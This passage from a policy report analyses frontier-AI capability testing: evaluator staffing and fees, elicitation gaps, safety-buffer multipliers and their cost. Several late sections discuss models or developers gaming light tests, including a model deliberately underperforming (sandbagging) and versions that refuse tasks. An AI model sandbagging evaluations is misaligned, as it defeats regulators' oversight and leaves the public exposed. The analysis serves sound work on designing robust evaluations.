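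Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the Code's usual minimum of 20. Under the bill, a developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations to release a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by being slow. A buffer could provide a safer default by allowing release after a missed deadline only if the tests completed so far put the model well below the threshold.

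Good tests also may not influence government decisions. Transformer reports that the US government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision. A government can therefore block a model without knowing whether it has crossed a capability threshold, which defeats the purpose of a rule based on testing.

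### How many models could they test?

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, but most were probably much less thorough than a developer's own tests. In the middle case, those tests cost about $1.2 million for one model, not counting outside evaluators and shared items. CAISI's appropriations for fiscal 2024 to 2026 and its loan total $40 million. Even if it had spent all of that on evaluations, they would have cost less than $1 million each on average, and CAISI also writes standards and advises other agencies.

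Outsiders can't easily check CAISI's work because the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June, according to Transformer. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent director and that its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political pressure could change its findings, while others think a closer connection to the president could bring it more money. Such pressure is a more serious concern if a test result decides whether a company has legal duties, because both the company and the government may then want a particular answer.

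AISI has shown more of its testing in public, including its token experiments and the cyber tests it paused and rebuilt. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is evidence that AISI is capable, but weaker evidence that CAISI isn't, because CAISI may have reported problems privately. The AI Office's requests for information don't show whether its own staff can run a worst-case test.

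Staff numbers roughly limit how much testing each body could do. If each model needed five people for three months, as in the middle case, testing 20 models a year would take 25 full-time staff. AISI could probably do this if enough of its staff have the right skills. The AI Office would need more than two-thirds of its evaluation unit, and CAISI would need almost all of its staff.

Testing 300 models a year would take 375 people, twice the entire staff of IFP's full version. A testing requirement might cover that many models if hundreds pass the EU's computing threshold. No existing body could test them all, so governments would have to concentrate on the few most capable ones and use lighter checks for the rest. They could also leave most ordinary tests to developers and private evaluators, check a sample of the results, and spend their own time on tests that require secret information.

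### Charging developers

Central testing would spread the fixed costs over many models. At middle-case prices, ten companies with two models each would spend about $60 million a year on testing. A government institute could do similar work on those 20 models for about $25 million. This estimate assumes about $1 million per model at IFP's staff rate, plus $5 million a year for shared tests, a secure environment and two laboratory trials. It excludes management costs and the fees that private evaluators would have charged.

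Developers could pay for this through fees, as drug companies help pay for the review of new medicines in the US. A flat fee would be $1.25 million per model. That would be manageable for a company with $5 billion in revenue, but it would be 2.5% of revenue for a company with $50 million. A levy on revenue would be easier on small firms. If the covered companies had $100 billion in revenue between them, a 0.025% levy would raise the same $25 million, and the smaller company would pay $12,500.

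The fee would come on top of a developer's own testing costs unless the law let the government's work replace some of them. In the EU, Article 55 places the duty to evaluate on the provider, so the government couldn't simply take it over. If a government test could replace outside evaluators, it would remove about $1 million from the middle-case bill, and the fee would add little overall.

Fee income could grow with the number of models, while an annual appropriation doesn't grow automatically. But an agency that depends on fees may avoid upsetting the companies that pay them. The law should therefore set the fee and require developers to pay it whatever the test result, so that they can't threaten to withhold it. IFP supports raising private money through a foundation that could accept donations from industry and philanthropists for CAISI's work. It sees this as an addition to public funding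 for CAISI's core work, which is sensible because a company can stop donating after an unwelcome test.

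## How large must a buffer be to stand in for elicitation?

If nobody can run a worst-case test on every model, many models will get a lighter one. Relying on the lighter test is safe only if the buffer covers the ability that the test failed to draw out. For hacking, AISI's experiments suggest that a cheap test and a thorough one differ by a factor of about seven, and the factor seems to grow as models improve. For biology, there is too little evidence to support any figure.

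### The rule as a multiplier

A buffer of 20 points makes sense on a test scored out of 100. Time horizons run from minutes to weeks, so a multiplier suits them better. If M is the measured ability, T the capability threshold and b the buffer factor, the rule is to treat the model as having crossed the threshold when

M × b ≥ T.

Let g be the true elicitation gap, also written as a factor, so that the best possible elicitation would find an ability of M × g. The rule can then fail in two ways:

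- It misses a dangerous model if M × b < T ≤ M × g, which can happen only when g is larger than b.
- It raises a false alarm if M × g < T ≤ M × b, which can happen only when b is larger than g.

Suppose the threshold is 14 hours and the true gap is sevenfold, so a model is dangerous if it measures 2 hours or more on the light test. With b = 4, the rule applies only from 3.5 hours and misses every model that measures between 2 and 3.5. With b = 10, it applies from 1.4 hours and raises a false alarm for models between 1.4 and 2. Models outside these ranges are still classified correctly.

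Multiplying a score of zero by a buffer b still gives zero, however large b is. No model completed AISI's simulated network The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 2.5 million would score every model at zero. A light test therefore has to include easier tasks or give credit for partial progress.

The gap also varies between models, so a regulator has to decide how often it will accept a miss. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a way to think about this. In their model, testers estimate a system's danger by the most dangerous level that any test detects, which can only be a lower bound. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with detection rate k, their formula implies that the estimate falls more than B below the truth with probability

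e^(−kB).

The average gap is then about 1/k. If it is 10 points, a 10-point buffer would miss a model exactly at the threshold 37% of the time, a 20-point buffer 14% and a 30-point buffer 5%. Real gaps may follow a different pattern, but a buffer equal to the average gap is too small.

### What the hacking data imply

AISI estimated models' 80% time horizons on its narrow hacking tasks at different token budgets. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate at the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14, a factor of seven. For one recent model, the estimate rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, a factor of six. A regulator that used the smaller budget as its light test would therefore need a roughly sevenfold buffer.

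A second measurement suggests a slightly larger factor. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that when Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is a 3.4-fold gain from five times the tokens. If the horizon kept growing at this rate, twenty times the tokens would multiply it by almost ten. Lyptus measured 50% horizons, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but a factor of seven to ten is a reasonable first range.

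The range could easily be too low, because the models in AISI's narrow hacking tests were still improving at 50 million tokens. If AISI's sevenfold gain reflects a steady power law, the factor would be 11 for a full test at 100 million tokens and 49 for one at a billion. Both figures are extrapolations, and the second goes far beyond the data.

Even the sevenfold figure rests on few long tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that only six tasks in the suite took eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, its 14-hour estimate must extrapolate from a fitted curve. The same post says that success rates without the 2.5-million cap were too high to calculate a horizon. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt even with the cap, so those tasks couldn't show any gap for that model.

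A buffer does have the practical advantage that the light test has to be accurate only up to T ÷ b. With a threshold of 40 hours and a sevenfold buffer, that is 5.7 hours, well within the range of AISI's suite. Testing the threshold directly would require tasks that take an expert a week.

### A factor belongs to its scale

The same extra effort can raise measured capability by very different factors, depending on the scale. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of simulated networks, found gains of up to 59% when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million. A 1.6-fold buffer would cover those gains, so the sevenfold figure from time horizons would be far too cautious here.

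Success rates need yet another treatment. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a sixfold increase, which is impossible for a model that starts at 50%. Multiplying the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) avoids this problem. Going from 5% to 30% multiplies the odds by about eight, and the same multiplier takes a model from 50% to 89%.

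Even on one scale, the same multiple can represent different gains in capability at different points. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 software tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder outside that range. A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in capability than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

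If the same is true of hacking tasks, a little extra elicitation could multiply a short time horizon many times over, and a buffer calibrated on models with 2-hour horizons would be too small for a model with a 5-minute horizon. This matters less if the threshold is a week, because the weaker model would still be below it even if its horizon had been underestimated tenfold.

### Why a fixed factor wears out

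AISI also found that the trend in time horizons for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The gap between the two tests is therefore widening. If g₀ is today's gap and d is the number of months in which the horizon doubles on the light test, the gap after t months is

g(t) = g₀ × 2^(0.6t ÷ d).

AISI's February estimate of d was 4.7 months. A gap that starts at seven would reach about 12 after six months and 20 after a year. This calculation is only illustrative, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the 60% figure, and AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the earlier trend. But a buffer fixed in law at seven would probably be too small within months.

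Widening the buffer to cover the best models would create more false alarms for the others, since older models gain less from large budgets. Suppose b is 12 and a model from a smaller developer has a gap of only three. The rule would trigger when the model's measured horizon was a quarter of the level at which it became dangerous. That is two doublings too early, or more than nine months at 4.7 months per doubling. A separate factor for models well behind the frontier would reduce these errors, but the regulator would need evidence that their gaps are smaller.

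### Gaps that don't come from tokens

Besides having a short token budget, a light test may leave out techniques that improve a model's performance. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed cheap ways to improve a finished model, such as better prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning. They converted each gain into the extra training computation that would have had the same effect. Most of the methods were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, although fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The review covers models from before agents could work for hours, and a multiple of training computation can't be converted directly into a multiple of time horizon. Even so, a cheap technique that testers leave out can matter as much as a new generation of model.

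McFadyen and colleagues more recently measured some of these gains on the models themselves. They compared results at the largest token budget commonly used for each of five benchmarks with results at a still larger one. They also compared a model's first answer with the best result it reached when it could keep submitting new ones. The table gives the average gains in percentage points, except that HealthBench's gain from more tokens is in the benchmark's own points and its gain from resubmission counts answers that beat the median score.

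| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain from more tokens | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The token gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the starting token budgets were already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. A buffer therefore has to be tied to a specified light test, because a developer could otherwise cut the test's token budget and keep the same b.

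On HealthBench, extra tokens added almost nothing but resubmission added a lot, so a buffer calibrated only on token budgets would leave out the gain from resubmission. Gains also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the average gain from more tokens was 11.7 points with a spread of 11.0, so some models gained far more than the average and others very little.

Giving a few models every technique at once and comparing the results with the light test is a more reliable way to size the buffer than multiplying separate factors together. If longer runs multiply a score by seven, better tools by 1.5 and fine-tuning by two, the product is 21, but that isn't a safe estimate of the combined gain. Some of these gains overlap, since resubmitting also uses tokens, and others may reinforce each other, since a fine-tuned model may make better use of a long run.

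### Can one factor serve both hacking and biology?

The sevenfold figure makes no sense on most biology tests. Experts average about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test. If a regulator set its threshold there and applied a sevenfold buffer, the rule would cover any model scoring above about 3%. An additive buffer would fit the scale better, but someone would still have to measure how many points it should be.

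The gap in biology also has different causes. In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, removing refusals and adding a web browser helped with biology but not with hacking. Extra tokens may matter less in biology than in hacking, as they did on HealthBench. But HealthBench measures medical advice, and AISI says it is unclear how far its own hacking results apply elsewhere.

Moving from a question set to the laboratory adds further uncertainty. In the trial with 153 novices, the upper end of the confidence interval for AI's effect on completing all the core tasks was 11 times the lower end. That range is wider than the sevenfold hacking buffer.

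Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They try to derive common thresholds from expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They can fill in this formula for hacking, though they assumed many of the values themselves, but they find the evidence on biology too thin for a defensible number.

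Regulators should therefore set the two buffers separately. Until someone measures the biology gap, a light biology test can support a decision only at the extremes. A model that fails easy questions even without safeguards is probably below the threshold, and one that beats specialists needs either fuller testing or the protections.

### Buffers that companies have used

Companies have used buffers for years, mainly to allow for progress between tests. In 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* required tests for dangerous capabilities at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. By Version 2.2 (2025), the time interval was six months, and the company could deploy a model that was "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds.

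The compute interval was specific enough for outsiders to check, but it would have been a narrow buffer against weak elicitation. If most of the cheap methods in Davidson's review improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, a test that left out one of them could underestimate a model's capabilities by more than the whole interval covered. The time interval addressed this problem only by prompting a new test.

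Anthropic has since changed its approach. Its original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Keeping that commitment depended on early warning. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 to centre on a safety roadmap and risk reports, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps that structure.

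Google DeepMind uses the term "safety buffer". *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its report on that family of models, describes alert thresholds set "significantly below" DeepMind's critical capability levels. The company chose these thresholds so that a model below them would be unlikely to reach the critical level before the next regular test.

A buffer that covers both progress and weak elicitation must be much wider than one that covers either alone. On AISI's trends, six months of progress would multiply the light-test horizon by 2.4 and the elicitation gap by 1.7. If the gap starts at a factor of seven, the combined factor is about 29.

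Even relying on a buffer assumes steady progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's assumption of "approximate continuity", that general abilities don't leap ahead when computing and research effort rise gradually. If this holds, a buffer tied to computing, like Anthropic's original one, is safer than one tied to months, because the assumption doesn't limit how fast progress may be in calendar time.

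Google DeepMind's description doesn't give the size of its buffer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found no quantified safety margin in the company's framework in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They argue that thresholds need margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. They also scored all 12 companies in their assessment below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. A company that hasn't said how many misses it would tolerate can't show that its buffer is wide enough.

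OpenAI has applied a margin case by case. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex* report says it treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. This has the same effect as a buffer, but another developer couldn't tell from this decision what score would have led to the opposite one.

### Writing the budget into the threshold

Part of the difficulty is that M × g refers to the best possible elicitation, which nobody can observe. Anterola and colleagues propose replacing it with a specified test. Their lowest hacking threshold is a completed attack on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens per attempt, a fixed scaffold and a preset number of attempts. They point out that a threshold without a stated budget is more permissive than it looks, because a model that fails at 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

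Fixing the budget makes the gap measurable. If the light test uses 10 million tokens, g is the ratio between a model's results at 100 million and at 10 million, and testers can find it by running both. But the rule then no longer covers an attacker who can afford a billion tokens. To cover that attacker, a regulator would have to choose a lower threshold or raise the budget as tokens get cheaper.

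The number of attempts needs as much care as the budget. Under the proposal, a model crosses the threshold when the lower confidence bound on its completion rate is above zero. The proposal's method for calculating that bound always puts it above zero after a single completion, so the bound offers no extra protection against a fluke. The larger danger is missing a capability the model has. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 failures in a row.

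Partial progress can give earlier warning. In results collected by Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and never finished in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged about 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished twice in ten attempts (three times in AISI's own report) and Mythos Preview six times. A buffer set at 16 steps would have given warning before any model finished. But completion rates differed at least twofold between two models with similar averages, so the step count is a rough guide to the gap.

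### Calibration depends on full tests

Every figure for b in this section comes from giving a model a much larger budget and seeing what changed, so a regulator can exempt most developers from such tests only if others keep running them.

Suppose testers fully elicit n models and set the buffer b to the largest gap they find. If the next model comes from the same population, the chance that its gap exceeds b is 1 ÷ (n + 1). That chance is 9% after ten models, and reducing it to 5% takes 19.

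However, new models don't come from the same population as older ones, because they tend to gain more from large budgets. Testers also can't transfer results task by task. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, though they improve on average. Recent full tests of frontier models are therefore much more useful for calibration than a large archive of old tests.

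A model that deliberately underperforms in tests could have a gap of any size, and a buffer calibrated on models that did their best would not cover it. The reference tests also stop short of the models' limits, so b leaves out whatever those tests missed.

A workable system would require full tests of the most capable new models and require testers to publish both the light and full scores on the same tasks. Regulators could then use those scores to update b every few months for other developers. If the law instead let every developer rely on the buffer, few if any full tests would be run, and b would stay fixed while the gap between light and full scores kept growing.

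## When is a buffer cheaper than elicitation?

A buffer saves a developer much of its testing bill but creates other costs. False alarms lead to unnecessary safeguards and delayed launches, and misses harm the public. The buffer is cheaper overall when

f × D + m × H < E,

where f is the chance of a false alarm and D is its cost. E is the extra cost of full elicitation compared with a light test. H is the expected harm from a missed model, and m is how much likelier a miss is with the buffer than with full elicitation. If a model really has crossed the threshold, its developer needs safeguards under either rule, so their cost cancels out.

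### Two firms with the same testing bill

Suppose full elicitation costs $3 million more than a light test, whoever pays. This is roughly the difference between the middle and low budgets for one model. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a false alarm that would delay the launch by two weeks.

For a model that earns $5 billion a year, two weeks' revenue is about $192 million, so the expected cost of a false alarm is about $38 million, and spending $3 million to avoid it is clearly worthwhile. For a model that earns $20 million a year, the same delay costs about $0.8 million and the expected cost is $0.15 million, so its developer would do better to accept the buffer. Leaving aside the harm from misses, the two options cost the same at a revenue of about $390 million a year.

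The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time. All figures are illustrative and in millions of dollars.

| Change | $5 billion model: buffer | $5 billion model: full test | $20 million model: buffer | $20 million model: full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 3 | 0.15 | 3 |
| The delay loses only 5% of two weeks' revenue | 1.9 | 3 | 0.01 | 3 |
| The full test delays the launch by four weeks | 38.4 | 387 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
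| A false alarm costs a year's revenue | 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Misses add $5 million in expected harm | 43.4 | 3 | 5.15 | 3 |

The first change matters because a firm that delays a launch doesn't lose all of the revenue. Customers may keep paying for the firm's older model or buy the new one two weeks later. If the larger firm would lose less than about 8% of two weeks' revenue, it should accept the buffer too.

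Full testing also takes time, usually at least 20 business days under the Code. That is four weeks, twice as long as the delay from a false alarm. The larger firm gains from testing only if it delays the launch by less than about two and a half days, which means doing nearly all of the work before the model is otherwise ready.

The test may not give a clear answer either. In a post about version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high. A laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results. In the example, a test is still worth $3 million to the larger firm if it has at least an 8% chance of clearing a harmless model. A firm earning $1 billion would need a chance of about 39%.

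### Safeguards that a model didn't need

A false alarm creates extra work as well as delay. Under Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer that can't show that a model's risks are acceptable must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. The Code also requires tests of whether the safeguards withstand deliberate attacks, such as attempts to retrain the model. A developer that accepts the buffer therefore replaces some capability testing with safeguard testing.

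The cost of the safeguards depends on the threshold. Anthropic says it built its current protections against chemical and biological misuse "at reasonable costs", mainly using filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. A firm that already has such filters can apply them to its next model fairly cheaply. The smaller firm in the example may have to build them from scratch, but the buffer would still be cheaper unless the safeguards cost more than about $14 million.

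Anthropic warns that costs may not stay reasonable at higher levels of capability. It cites a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". If a law demanded such security, a buffer below the threshold could keep a harmless model off the market. A false alarm could then cost a year's revenue or more, and both firms would gain by testing.

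Unnecessary safeguards also burden legitimate users. A filter that blocks dangerous virology will probably block some vaccine research too. The Code's recitals encourage developers to reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful medical abilities, and acknowledge that this takes more technical effort. A developer that knows only its model's light-test score will have trouble deciding what to block.

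### Harm from the models it misses

The harm from a dangerous model that testing misses doesn't shrink with its developer's revenue, since a misuser may need only one account. In their risk model, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor that depends on how people can access the AI model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for access limited to vetted users, and can be higher for open weights.

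California's and New York's laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, or to death or serious injury for more than 50 people. Suppose a missed model has a 1% chance of contributing to $1 billion in damage, and the buffer misses five more models in every hundred than full elicitation would. The expected harm is then $0.5 million per model. Adding the smaller firm's $0.15 million in expected delay brings the buffer's total cost to $0.65 million, well below the $3 million cost of full elicitation. If the chance of damage is 10%, the expected harm is $5 million and full elicitation is cheaper. The two options cost the same when the chance is just under 6%.

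Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to say whether they are above or below 6%. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion in harm a year worldwide, including spending on defence, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A missed model that raised that total by 0.02% would do $100 million of harm, the same as in the 10% case.

The smaller firm would prefer the buffer either way, because most of the harm would fall on other people, so a regulator can't leave the decision entirely to the firm. The regulator could widen the buffer. If that raised the chance of a false alarm from 20% to 60%, the expected delay would cost the smaller firm $0.46 million and the larger one $115 million. For the smaller firm, a wide buffer might protect the public about as well as testing does, at a much lower cost, provided the safeguards cost less than about $4 million.

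### When a false alarm ends the release

A developer that releases a model's weights may have to cancel the release after a false alarm, because it can't deal with the alarm by putting filters on its own servers. If cancelling costs the smaller firm a year's revenue, the expected loss is $4 million, so paying $3 million for a full test makes sense.

However, malicious fine-tuning makes a full test of an open-weight model more expensive. With a $1 million fine-tuning budget, full elicitation costs about $4 million extra, so the two options cost about the same. With a $10 million budget, the buffer is much cheaper again.

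Revenue also understates the value of a release, because other people can use the weights for free. If researchers and defenders would gain $50 million from a release, a 20% chance of wrongly cancelling it costs them an expected $10 million. The developer has little reason to count that loss when it decides whether to test. A grant for testing could therefore be good value for the public even if the developer wouldn't pay for the test.

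Missing a dangerous capability is also worse when a model's weights are open, since nobody can recall them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore calls for a margin of safety, especially for open weights, and suggests setting the threshold halfway to human expert level. Such a threshold for biology would probably have blocked the release of OpenAI's gpt-oss, since the retrained model roughly matched o3, which had outscored most virologists.

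A staged release can make a false alarm less expensive. The Code's examples of safeguards include initially withholding the weights from download. The developer could sell access to the model on its own servers while finishing the full tests, but it would have to protect that version from misuse and theft.

### Practical arguments for each approach

A buffer gives developers and regulators a predictable rule. A developer can run the light test in a few days and learn its duties before it plans the launch. An inspector can repeat the test without judging whether the developer's engineers tried hard enough. Fewer testers have to make a model more dangerous or let it attack realistic networks, which reduces the risk of accidents during testing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argues that, because evidence is scarce, regulators should aim for "good, not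 perfect" thresholds rather than wait for ideal ones, and should err on the side of safety.

A margin can also cover improvements that no test on release day could find. METR (2024) suggested a margin to allow for later improvements by the developer or by outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights. *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers can argue that a system is safe, gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it was hard to rule out that better scaffolding could make such a system dangerous. The paper concludes that an argument based on a model's inability to cause harm is conservative only with a large margin. These works propose adding a margin to good testing and don't claim that a margin can replace it.

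The savings from a buffer will probably shrink as models improve. *Safety Cases* predicts that systems able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would have some dangerous capabilities, so developers couldn't rely on inability arguments for them. Anthropic's biology results already show part of this problem. Once every new frontier model scores inside the buffer, the light test no longer distinguishes between them, and the rule effectively requires safeguards for all of them.

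Full elicitation is better than a fixed buffer at separating models that need safeguards from those that don't, and it gives developers a reason to investigate. A firm that spends $3 million on testing and finds that its model is harmless can launch without the extra safeguards, whereas under a fixed buffer that finding would not change what the firm had to do. The AI Security Institute also thinks elicitation experiments may offer a low-cost way to predict future models' capabilities. But the accuracy argument is much stronger for hacking than for biology, where even expensive tests can fail to show whether a model needs safeguards.

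A firm that relies only on a buffer can also avoid finding out what its model can do. The smaller firm in the example would add safeguards and stop investigating. Anthropic says that uncertainty about whether its models had passed a threshold weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

More testing might not change what the smaller firm does, because its safeguards are already in place. The results would be most useful to regulators, who need them to set buffers, and to other developers with similar models. That is a good reason to share the cost of full tests, but a weaker reason to make every small firm pay for its own.

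### A light test that triggers a full one

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* relays a proposal to start with cheap public benchmarks and use expert red-teaming only if the score suggests a model could be dangerous. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post, suggests that a laboratory unable to turn a threshold into one test score could use two. Reaching the lower score would trigger a reassessment, and the upper score would be a conservative commitment.

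*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares AI with UK nuclear regulation, which also uses two limits. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Those limits apply to risk, whereas a capability threshold applies only to what a model can do and leaves out much of what determines the risk, such as who might attack. AI regulators could also set two limits, but they would need to choose their own numbers.

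Suppose the capability threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours and the buffer is sevenfold. A model that measures below 5.7 hours on the light test needs neither safeguards nor a full test, and one that measures above 40 hours needs safeguards. For a model in between, the developer can choose either safeguards or a full test. If 30 of every 100 models fall in between, and 20 of those are harmless, the larger firm would test all 30, at an average cost of $0.9 million per model released. The smaller firm would accept the safeguards, and unnecessary delays would cost it an average of $0.15 million per model. Both would spend less than the $3 million per model that compulsory testing costs.

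For this to work, the light test has to happen early enough for the full one to finish before launch. The Code already allows early light tests, but they don't replace the full assessment, so a good result wouldn't save a signatory much money.

A regulator or an evaluator of its choice could check the light test cheaply by rerunning it. A hacking test of 1,000 short attempts would cost at most $10,000 in tokens at $4 per million. But a developer could train its model to do badly on the test. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked in a 2025 call for research how easily someone could do this in a way that is hard to detect. More crudely, the developer could submit a version of the model that refuses the tasks.

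Secret tasks would help, and so would fully testing a random sample of the models that pass. Suppose the regulator fully tests 10% of them and full tests always catch cheating. To deter a firm from cheating to avoid a $3 million test, the fine would have to exceed $30 million. With a fine of €15 million (about $16 million), the regulator would have to fully test almost one in five. Fines would deter the larger firm less, because it would be fined $150 million (3% of $5 billion) and cheating could save it a two-week delay worth $192 million. The threat of having to withdraw the model would probably deter cheating more than a fine would.

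### A buffer that shrinks with effort

A regulator could also allow a smaller buffer for a developer that tests more thoroughly. Part of the reduction can be automatic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a developer might check whether the upper end of a confidence interval is below the threshold, and collect more data if the interval overlaps it. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model completes half of its tasks. With 50 independent tasks, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 62%, so the model fails. With 100 tasks, it is about 58%, so the model passes. A regulator can easily check this calculation, but it accounts only for sampling error, not for weak elicitation.

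Rewarding better elicitation is harder. Suppose the threshold is again 40 hours, and regulators multiply the result by seven after a light test and by three after a documented full test. A model measured at 8 hours on the light test fails, because 8 × 7 is 56. If the full test raises the measurement to 12 hours, the model passes, because 12 × 3 is 36. But a more determined tester might have measured 30 hours, which would fail the model, so the developer does best under this rule by running a test that looks thorough but finds little.

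A developer could spend the required tokens on runs that are already stuck, or assign staff to techniques that it expects to fail. Receipts and timesheets wouldn't reveal this. Open Philanthropy lists as open questions how to measure the human effort that goes into prompts and scaffolding, and how much each further investment adds.

The AI Office could do some of the checking. The Code requires developers to justify their safety margins and to report how they elicited the model and what resources the testers had. They must also send at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a fault spoiled half of the runs, five samples would include a bad run 97% of the time. If it spoiled a tenth of them, five samples would include one only 41% of the time. The Office can ask for more, and 50 samples would almost certainly include a bad run in either case.

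A better check is to let outsiders try to beat the developer's score. The regulator could give an independent evaluator the model, the developer's scaffold and a fixed budget, and allow the smaller buffer only if the evaluator raises the score only slightly. Two people working for a month would cost about $80,000 at the staff rate used earlier, plus the cost of tokens. The regulator, not the developer, should choose the evaluator.

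### Full tests for a few reference models

Fully testing five of 20 models to calibrate the buffer would cost $15 million a year, compared with $60 million for fully testing all 20. If all the developers shared the cost, each would pay $750,000 per model.

A government institute or an independent evaluator would have to run both the light and full tests on the reference models, and a second team could repeat some of the runs. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on their own private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. A shared procedure would make the results comparable.

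Developers of the reference models would have an incentive to make the gap look small, because a narrow buffer would help their other models. They could offer an older model as a reference because it gains little from a large token budget. They could also train a reference model on tasks like those in the light test. This would raise its light score but might leave its full score almost unchanged, so the measured gap would shrink. The higher light score wouldn't hurt the developer, since the model would get a full test anyway.

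Regulators should therefore choose the reference models themselves and keep some of the light-test tasks secret. A developer that relies on the buffer has the opposite incentive, to lower its model's light-test score, so this system would also need random full tests.
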